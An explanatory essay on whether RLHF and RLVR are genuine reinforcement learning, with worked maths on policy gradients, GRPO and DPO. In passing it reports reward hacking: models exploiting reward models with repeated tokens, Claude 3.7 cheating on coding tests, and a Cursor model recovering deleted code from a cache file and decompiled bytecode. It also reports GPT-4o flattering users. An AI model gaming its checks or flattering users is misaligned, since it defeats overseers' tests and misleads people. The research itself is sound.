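# The practitioners' case that RLHF and RLVR are real reinforcement learning

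## What Karpathy and Sutton object to

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models in which people compare a model's answers and an optimiser makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Two prominent researchers have objected to associating it with reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that RLHF is "just barely RL". A year later Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argued that language models lack the goals and experience that the field is about. Many of the people who train these models disagree, most prominently Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF.

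### The reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. Its policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The environment responds with a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which is just a number, and with a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, and the agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, written $J(\pi)$:

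$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is short for $r(s_t, a_t)$, $\tau$ is a trajectory (one full run of states and actions), and $p_\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories that the policy and the environment produce together. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

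Lambert's RLHF Book illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. If the room is at 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees over four steps, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.54. A policy that heated the room sooner would get a higher return. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

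The subscript in $p_\pi$ means that trajectories depend on the policy. The agent therefore learns from data that its own behaviour generates, and the data change when the policy does. Supervised learning has no such loop because its examples are fixed in advance.

### How a language model becomes a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. Repeating the prediction produces a whole answer, as Lambert explains in his lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). That is already the form of a policy. The prompt $x$ plus the text written so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of the token probabilities:

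$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

What a pretrained model lacks is a reward, and RLHF supplies one in three steps. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, which teaches it to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text. This took roughly 10,000 examples.
2. Reward model. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its output is a single score for any answer. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts.
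3. Optimisation. The model writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm shifts the model's weights towards the answers that scored well.

These figures are the ones Lambert reports in the RLHF Book, where he also gives a rounder 100,000 as typical of the second and third steps in recipes of that period. The third step usually carries a brake, a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one that came out of the first step. With $r_\theta$ for the reward model and $\beta$ for the strength of the brake, the objective becomes

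$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The sum over time steps has gone, and so has the discount factor. Lambert is open about how much else changes, and sets out the differences himself:

| | Standard RL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained language model |
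| Reward | Part of the environment | A network trained on human preferences |
| Action | One move | A whole answer |
| What the action changes | The next state | Usually nothing; the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| Episode | Many steps | Often one |

Standard RLHF is close to a bandit problem, in which an agent takes one action and receives one reward, and the action has no effect on later situations. Lambert, though not a critic, concludes that while RL inspired RLHF's optimisers and formulation, the implementation is "very distinct from traditional RL".

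Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating, but the score comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) coined the term in autumn 2024 in their paper on the Tülu 3 models, as he recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*.

### Karpathy's AlphaGo comparison

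Karpathy's post came before the term RLVR existed, and he aimed it at RLHF alone. DeepMind trained AlphaGo by having it play games and reinforcing the play that won, until it surpassed the best human players. Karpathy imagined that DeepMind had used RLHF instead. Human raters would have picked the one they preferred from pairs of board positions. DeepMind would have used about 100,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model to imitate the raters' preferences, according to the summary in The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*. The program would then have learned to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

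Karpathy expected little from such a program, for two reasons. Raters can misjudge who is winning a position, so the program would be trained toward the wrong objective. He considered the second problem worse. The reward model is a large network trained on a limited set of positions, so an optimiser searching for high scores will eventually reach strange positions, unlike any in that set, that the network rates highly by accident.

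He thought that both faults carry over to language models. The reward model is "just a vibe check", as Willison (2024) quotes the post. It measures what human raters tend to like rather than whether an answer solves the problem. Training also cannot run for long, because the model soon learns to exploit the reward model. Karpathy's example was a model that starts answering all sorts of prompts with "the" repeated over and over, because for some reason the reward model scores this as excellent. Adding such cases to the reward model's training data fixes them, but the model can still find others. So engineers stop after hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving as long as it was rewarded for winning.

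Karpathy concluded from this that, as of 2024, nobody had convincingly shown "production-grade actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale. He saw the reward as the obstacle. A computer can determine who won a game of Go with very little computation. Willison reproduces Karpathy's list of tasks that lack such a clear result: summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. Karpathy called the problem hard but "not in principle impossible", and thought that whoever solved it might get a language model that could beat people at open-ended problem solving. The tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, however, since one can run the Java and Python programs on the same inputs and compare the results, but there is no similar test for a joke.

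In the post, Karpathy granted that RLHF is a useful tool on balance, mainly because judging is easier than writing. An average rater would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several.

Practitioners largely accept Karpathy's criticism of reward models. Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind researcher, told Lambert in December 2024 that the field is "terrible" at modelling reward (Interconnects, *Interviewing Finbarr Timbers on the "We are So Back" Era*). He suspected, as an outsider, that the first release of Meta's Llama 2 was poor largely because Meta had overfitted it to its reward model. Lambert's RLHF Book treats over-optimization as inevitable when the target is a reward model, meaning that the measured reward keeps rising after real quality stops improving. Lambert also accepts a version of Karpathy's "vibe check" criticism. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's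 *Transcript for State of AI in 2026* (2026), he said RLHF in a way averages many people's feedback, and he thought this made it hard for a model to write incisively.

The comparison with Go is weaker in one respect, because the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had also begun by imitating human games. DeepMind dropped human data only with the program's successors the following year. Starting from human examples therefore cannot distinguish RLHF from the "actual RL" of Karpathy's post. The two differ in the reward and in how long one can safely optimise for it.

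### Sutton's objection and the defenders

Unlike Karpathy, Sutton was not interested in repairing the reward. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that large language models are about "mimicking people" and have no goal that would make one thing right to say and another wrong. He argued that they learn from records of what people did, and never from what happens after their own actions in ordinary use.

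The phrase "dead end", now associated with this position, comes from Dwarkesh Patel's headline for his interview with Sutton. Sutton's objection carries weight because he won the 2024 Turing Award and invented many of RL's main techniques, including policy-gradient methods, the family of update rules that RLHF uses.

Lambert's background is in RL. He earned a doctorate at Berkeley and joined the AI company Hugging Face in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, he wrote a blog post about RLHF that spread so widely that the company had him form a team around the subject. From October 2023 until the summer of 2026 he worked at Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models and the recipes for training them. He now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training (everything done to a language model after its pretraining on large amounts of text). The RLHF Book is free on the web, and Manning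 published a print edition in July 2026. Lambert has built a career on these methods and is hardly a neutral judge of them, so his concessions carry more weight than his enthusiasm.

He appears never to have replied directly to Karpathy's post or Sutton's interview, so his answer has to come from the book, his newsletter Interconnects and podcasts. Most of this material addresses working engineers who want to know what helps a model, so the two sides often mean different things by "real".

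### Three meanings of "real" reinforcement learning

The easiest test for real reinforcement learning is whether the training fits the formal definition. RLHF passes, since it has a policy, actions and a reward, and an episode can be a single step. Karpathy's thought experiment also runs an RL algorithm against the reward model, so he and Lambert barely differ here. But the definition excludes very little. When Lambert asked Timbers to define the field in Interconnects, Timbers began with states, actions and rewards, then immediately noted that supervised learning could be described in the same terms. He preferred to keep the name for sequential decisions under uncertainty in which the agent has to explore and discover something new. By that standard, he said, RLHF is great but is not "true reinforcement learning", and he admitted that he was gatekeeping. Lambert did not defend RLHF. He found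 it "silly" that in RLHF the people who train the model also control its environment, which is a reward model they made themselves.

RL can also be "real" in the sense that simpler training would not produce the same model. Many companies doubted this in 2023, when it was common to say that instruction tuning, another name for SFT, was enough for alignment. Direct preference optimization (DPO) came next. It trains directly on preference pairs and needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. Lambert helped to popularise DPO, but he still holds in the RLHF Book that RL-based methods "continue to win out". He writes that the updates generally help the model a lot, though the effect is hard to quantify and the literature does not fully explain it. His most concrete example is Tülu 3, whose RL stage used only mathematics prompts and left the model's other abilities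 intact. The continued spread of RL through an industry that pays heavily for it is some evidence that it is needed, but wide adoption cannot show what a cheaper method would have achieved with the same money and attention.

The most demanding sense is the one Karpathy had in mind, that the training can do for language models what RL did in Go and carry them past the people they learned from. Neither the formula nor a better score than SFT shows that it can. Lambert's own favourite account of post-training, which he calls the elicitation theory, even seems to count against it. The theory is that the pretrained model determines "the vast majority of the potential" and post-training draws it out, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season getting more speed from the same chassis. But he expects the theory to hold mainly for lighter training recipes and to fit the most compute-intensive models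 less well. In November 2026, he wrote in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training had gone in 18 months from a fairly lightweight process to "the core lever of frontier model progress".

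## Whether the update rule is reinforcement learning or weighted imitation

The defenders' most direct argument is that both RLHF and RLVR update the model's parameters by applying a policy gradient to its own scored answers, and that researchers used the same update on games and robots before they applied it to text. Critics reply that the update, when written out, looks a lot like supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each example.

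### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected score $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Ordinary calculus does not help directly, because a test suite returns only pass or fail and gives no slope to follow back to the weights. The policy gradient needs only the score itself. In the notation used for language models, the version that the RLHF Book derives is

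$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ A(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

- $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the change in the weights that raises the expected score fastest.
- $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over answers that the current model writes. In practice the trainer estimates it from a batch of samples.
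- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely. SFT uses this same term.
- $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, or how much better the answer scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The derivation uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ to turn the gradient of an average into an average that can be estimated by sampling. The environment's dynamics drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate from a small batch less noisy.

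Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, trains a second large network to predict the reward still to come at each token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and later used for its reasoning model R1, dispenses with that network. It samples $G$ answers to one prompt and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

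$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

usually with a KL penalty subtracted. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability now with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer stops receiving a push once its probability has risen by 20%. Engineers commonly take one to four steps on each batch. At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing and the update is an ordinary policy gradient, averaged over the length of each answer.

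### A worked example

Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.25, gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong answers less likely, weighting each wrong answer a third as heavily as the correct one.

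SFT on the correct answer alone would also raise that answer's probability, but it would not use the three failures. In a toy model with one adjustable score per complete answer, converted into probabilities by a softmax, SFT raises the score of the correct answer and lowers all the others in proportion to their probability, including correct answers that are worded differently. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so it lowers only the scores of the three failed answers and leaves those of unsampled answers unchanged. In a real network the answers share weights, so changing the probability of one also affects others.

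The weights on the examples also change as the model improves. If the model later gets three of the four answers right, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a correct answer has a third of its earlier weight. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no update, apart from any KL penalty. SFT would still train on the four correct answers.

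This dependence on the model's current behavior is the strongest part of the defenders' argument, though practice doesn't quite match the formula. The derivation assumes that the current weights generate every answer, but large systems generate answers on some machines while updating the model on others, so the answers often come from slightly older weights. The RLHF Book acknowledges that recent results with language models therefore tend to fall slightly outside the theory.

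### The bandit problem and tool use

Two of the differences from standard RL that the RLHF Book lists, the learned reward and the pretrained starting model, don't change the policy gradient. The advantage is a number whether the reward comes from a game or a neural network, so the gradient uses it the same way. Training adds a KL penalty because the pretrained model has abilities it could lose.

The bandit structure of standard RLHF, on the other hand, simplifies the problem itself. One reward covers the whole response, so GRPO gives the same advantage to a decisive step in a proof and to a pointless remark next to it. The response also does not affect the next prompt, so the model never has to accept a worse result now to reach a better position later. RLHF implementations almost always set the discount factor to 1 because, with a single reward for the whole response, there is no good reason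 to count some of its tokens for less.

PPO treats every token as an action and uses a second network to give each token its own advantage. But the transitions are trivial, because the next state is always the old text plus one token, and nothing outside the model responds.

Tool use introduces state transitions in the ordinary sense. When a coding agent runs a test suite, it receives an error message that depends on its earlier edits, and it then has to decide what to do next. The RLHF Book suggests that discounting may become relevant again in such settings, which are now a large part of post-training. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) describes RL phases with thousands of environments and hundreds of billions of tokens of interaction. The bandit description therefore fits the RLHF of 2022 much better than the training of current agents. However,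 a single score at the end of a long task still doesn't show which command deserved the credit, and GRPO in its usual form spreads that score evenly.

Lambert has conceded a good deal about ordinary RLHF. In the December 2024 Interconnects interview, Finbarr Timbers called RLHF "RL inspired fine tuning" and said that it does not need RL. He argued that a model scores outputs as good or bad and training makes the good ones more common, and that nobody has to read Sutton and Barto's standard textbook to do this. Lambert replied that an RL loss gives "a low percentage point boost" over DPO, which he found odd, but that this was not the core of RL. He added, "I agree." Timbers thought PPO was better than DPO, but that one could still have made ChatGPT with DPO. However, he could not imagine anyone building OpenAI's reasoning model o1 without RL.

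Lambert also described an accident that seems to favour RL. His team used far too high a learning rate during SFT of a 70-billion-parameter model, and its scores on knowledge tests fell. A round of RL brought the scores back to normal. He did not know why, or whether more SFT would have done the same, so an experiment would be needed to compare the two.

### Can fine-tuning match GRPO?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested the critics' claim in *RL in Name Only?*. They argue that the usual formulation is a degenerate decision process, because its states are only lists of past actions and it divides one final reward equally among all tokens. On this view, the prompt is the context of a bandit problem, and writing an answer token by token amounts to choosing one option from a huge set.

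Their derivation starts from the GRPO objective, drops the KL penalty and assumes that no ratio reaches the clipping limits. The advantage is the same for every token in an answer, so it moves outside the sum over tokens. With pass-or-fail rewards, the answers split into a correct group and an incorrect group. Leaving aside the averaging over length, the first gradient step becomes

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[A^{+}\sum_{i \in \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;+\; A^{-}\sum_{i \in \text{incorrect}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

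If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, then $A^{+} = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $A^{-} = -\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which gives the 1.73 and −0.58 of the worked example when $p = 0.25$. Samineni and colleagues replaced these weights with equal ones and called the result filtered iterative SFT. In each round, the current model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and training raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the incorrect ones. The method skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

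They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The scores are percentages of test problems solved.

| Model | Test | GRPO | Iterative SFT, correct and incorrect answers | Iterative SFT, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
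| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | not reported |

The results match closely on GSM8K but less closely on Countdown, where GRPO led by 5.5 points on the 1.5B model. Training the two Qwen-2.5 models on incorrect answers alone did about as well as the other methods on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown. Llama-3.2-1B scored zero on Countdown before training and after every method, as expected when a model almost never produces a correct answer to reinforce. The methods also generalised differently in one case. After training on GSM8K, the 3B Llama model solved 49.4% of the harder MATH-500 problems with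 iterative SFT but only 34.0% with GRPO, down from 40.8% before training.

The method that matches GRPO is SFT only in a loose sense. Its examples come from the current model, a checker grades them, and training makes the failed answers less likely, which ordinary SFT never does. It is in effect a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. Even the version that uses only correct answers is very close to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. One could as easily conclude that iterative SFT is RL as that GRPO is SFT. Samineni and colleagues credit the gains to sampling from the current model and filtering by outcome. They find that temporal credit assignment, the part of RL that works out which earlier decisions led to a later reward, is missing, though the models evidently did well without it on these short tasks.

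The same paper offers another explanation for the long reasoning that appears during GRPO training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that R1 was learning to think. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length. An incorrect answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but a tenth of that if it has 1,000, so longer incorrect answers are penalized less per token. On Countdown, the 1.5B model's incorrect answers grew much longer under GRPO and under iterative SFT on both correct and incorrect answers, but not when it trained on correct answers alone. This is a fault in one common implementation more than in RL itself. The RLHF Book points out that the division by length comes from coding practice and does not appear in the formal derivation.

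Hassid and colleagues make a broader claim, that all post-training is supervised learning because both SFT and RL ultimately depend on annotated data. They skipped pretraining and trained randomly initialized models on large sets of worked solutions. A 14B model reached 51.0% on a competitive programming test, against 60.3% for its pretrained counterpart. This shows how far SFT can go on a familiar kind of problem, but the experiments contain no RL, and Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that RL needs a pretrained model that can already produce some correct solutions. Their definition of supervised learning is also very wide. Textbooks separate supervised learning from RL by the kind of feedback the model gets: a worked solution shows it what to write, whereas a reward indicates only how well its own attempt did.

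### Why online training beats DPO

If GRPO is so close to SFT, why do companies bother with sampling and scoring? Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) frame this question in terms of information in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model trained on human comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and having the language model write more answers adds no human judgement. So training directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should work at least as well.

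For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^{+}$ and a rejected answer $y^{-}$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y^{+}) - r_\pi(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. (The formula sets the strength of the KL penalty to 1.) RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss but lets a separate network supply the score. Swamy and colleagues prove that if both routes can represent the same scoring functions and optimisation is perfect, RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policies. The reward model is then only a detour.

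Online training with a reward model worked better than offline training in these experiments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested both by training Pythia language models to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged how often their summaries beat ones written by people. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used the same human comparisons, starting model, DPO loss and settings. The win rates were 49.7% for offline DPO and 56.1% for online DPO at 1.4 billion parameters, and 54.9% and 60.8% at 2.8 billion. On the smaller model, a second pass of offline DPO reached only 52.2%, while a round of online training after the first offline pass reached 59.3% with no new human data.

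Neither version used a policy gradient. Lambert had credited the small advantage over DPO to the RL loss, but here newly sampled answers and a separate judge produced a gain of about six points with the same loss. This is evidence that performance depends more on how answers are sampled and scored than on the particular update rule.

Swamy and colleagues examined five explanations and found each of them incomplete:

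- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they contain no new preferences.
- Offline training might do a worse job of staying near the reference model. Yet adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap in earlier studies.
- Extra samples might make optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results.
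- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needed explaining.

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward model from fewer comparisons, and RL then searches only among the policies that score best under some simple reward model, whereas DPO has to search all possible policies directly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model of the language model's size.

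The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Two experiments fitted this prediction. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model cannot see, the score fell from 0.354 to 0.352. The second test is weaker because a reward model that cannot see the reference may be a poor judge, and training against a poor judge would not help under any theory. Most of the evidence also comes from one summarisation task and fairly small models. The authors claim only that they failed to falsify their explanation.

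The two papers do not conflict on the main result. The SFT in *RL in Name Only?* is online, training on new answers from the current model in every round, whereas standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Samineni and colleagues find that the exact weights on fresh answers matter little, while Swamy and colleagues find that fresh answers and a separate judge matter a good deal. The papers do differ over how much the bandit description explains. Samineni and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single choice, however many tokens it has. Swamy and colleagues count each token as a step, and in their experiments online training lost most of its advantage when answers were only two words long. They expect the advantage to grow on multi-turn and agentic tasks, which require more planning.

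Their puzzle about information also depends on where the score comes from. A reward model can only extend the judgements in its training data to new answers. Running tests on a program produces a new fact about that program, which no amount of training on those judgements could have supplied.

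## How the reward changed from human preferences to checkable answers

Karpathy criticised the reward model more than any other part of RLHF, and Lambert concedes a great deal about it. RLVR replaces the reward model with a check on the answer, which allows much longer training. Most of the practitioners' case now depends on that change.

### What a reward model measures

A rater who compares two answers picks the better one but doesn't say how much better it is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger of two answers wins more often. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the version that Lambert derives in the RLHF Book is

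$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the reward model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by a point and 1.31 if it trails by a point, so training mostly corrects pairs the network ranks in the wrong order. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer.

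Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. No score therefore means "correct", and unlike the reward for winning a game of Go, the score has no maximum at which an optimiser could stop.

The score is also an indirect measure of what developers want. They hope that raters' choices in a controlled setting match what users will find helpful, and that the network's scores match those choices. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy".

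This leads to over-optimisation. Some answers score highly because they are good and others because the network overrates them, and the optimiser reinforces both. Early in training, real improvements are easy to find. Later, more of the remaining gains in score come from the network's mistakes, and quality begins to fall. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model scores better on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects the quality of its answers.

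Researchers have measured the effect in two ways. In 2022, Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. When it optimised a language model against one reward model, the score from the other stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. This model labelled the data for training a second reward model, and the researchers optimised against the second while tracking the score from the first. Optimising too far could lower the gold-standard score, and the pattern changed smoothly with the size of the second model. The experiment shows how the two scores diverge, but because the gold standard was itself a network, it doesn't show how much human users would mind.

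In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter people excessively after an OpenAI update. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". He points out that preference data can cause this if it puts too much weight on being supportive and too little on being accurate.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

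Practitioners reply that RL agents have always gamed their rewards. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert gives an example from his earlier research on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot used to test RL algorithms. The robot was supposed to learn to run, and its reward depended on forward speed. After heavy tuning, it moved forward by turning cartwheels. Lambert concludes that over-optimization happens when the optimizer is stronger than the reward or environment it learns from.

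This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that gaming the reward disqualifies RLHF as RL, but it barely answers Karpathy's practical complaint that RLHF cannot run for long. The cheetah's reward measured speed correctly, and a researcher can add a penalty to prevent cartwheels. RLHF's reward comes from a large network, whose errors are much harder to list.

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel about a team that was training a model on math problems with another language model as the judge. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Fixing one such case leaves others to find, as with the repeated "the" in his 2024 post, and he thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. Lambert also regards over-optimization as unavoidable in RLHF, though a stronger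 KL penalty or an average over several reward models can delay it.

### Replacing the reward model with a checker

RLVR avoids the problem where a program can check the answer. Lambert illustrates it with a small arithmetic problem:

1. **Prompt.** The trainer gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as the sum of all prime numbers below 20.
2. **Samples.** The model writes several solutions and puts each final answer in a marked box.
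3. **Checker.** A short program extracts the number from the box and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
4. **Update.** A policy gradient makes the correct solutions more likely.

The cycle then repeats, often on the same problems. RLVR can train on a few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas SFT usually goes through its examples once or twice.

For code, the checker runs tests. Tests for a Fibonacci function might check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Many different programs would pass. Lambert and his colleagues dropped their first name for the method, "RL with ground truth rewards", because a task can have a reliable check without having a single right answer.

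Lambert calls learning from whether an answer is correct "almost the textbook definition" of RL, but he does not present it as new. Methods such as STaR (the "self-taught reasoner") and TRICE used correct answers as a training signal in 2022 and 2023. These earlier methods did not scale as far, or improved mathematics and coding but weakened other abilities. Tülu 3 used PPO with a reward for correct answers, and Lambert thinks its main advance was preserving the model's general performance.

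A checker doesn't reward adversarial strings like "dhdhdhdh", but it tests only part of the work. A solution that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out earns the full reward. So does a Fibonacci function that returns the three expected values and nonsense for every other input. Lambert writes that most RLVR set-ups can do without a reward model because models are robust to over-optimization in these domains, but his own evidence shows that this overstates their robustness. In his slides for *The art of the model*, he attributes the tendency of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to cheat on coding tasks to too much RL on imperfect tests.

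Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes more elaborate cases in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026). It created training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring. Developers can fix such faults more easily than a reward model's, for example by deleting the cache file, but a more capable model also finds more of them.

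### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained this way, in September 2024, as Willison (2025) recounts. DeepSeek published R1 and its recipe the following January. It began with an experiment, R1-Zero, in which it applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model without any SFT. The outputs of R1-Zero then helped to start the training of R1, which had four stages according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026):

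1. A "cold start" of SFT on reasoning examples, to give RL a better starting point.
2. RL on reasoning problems.
3. SFT on a selection of the model's own better answers, along with data that did not involve reasoning.
4. A final round of RL.

DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's outputs. Earlier recipes relied heavily on SFT and used a short RL stage to refine the result. In R1's training, RL produced the reasoning, and SFT prepared the model for RL or consolidated what the model had learned. DPO also began to disappear from the leading recipes.

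Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, gave a reason why SFT could not easily have done the same. SFT requires someone to write worked examples, but nobody knows what the best reasoning looks like for a language model or how it should recover from a mistake. The model has to find out what works for it by trying. This is a better argument for RL than the formula, though it doesn't show whether the training adds abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

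The method also needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems. Lambert notes that several sources found RL for reasoning viable only with leading models from about 2024 on.

### How much compute goes into RL

In February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release, Lambert called the new training "a far bigger deal than the emergence of RLHF" in the introduction to Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*. He thought RL might become the main driver of progress in language models, and that people might one day drop the "post" from "post-training".

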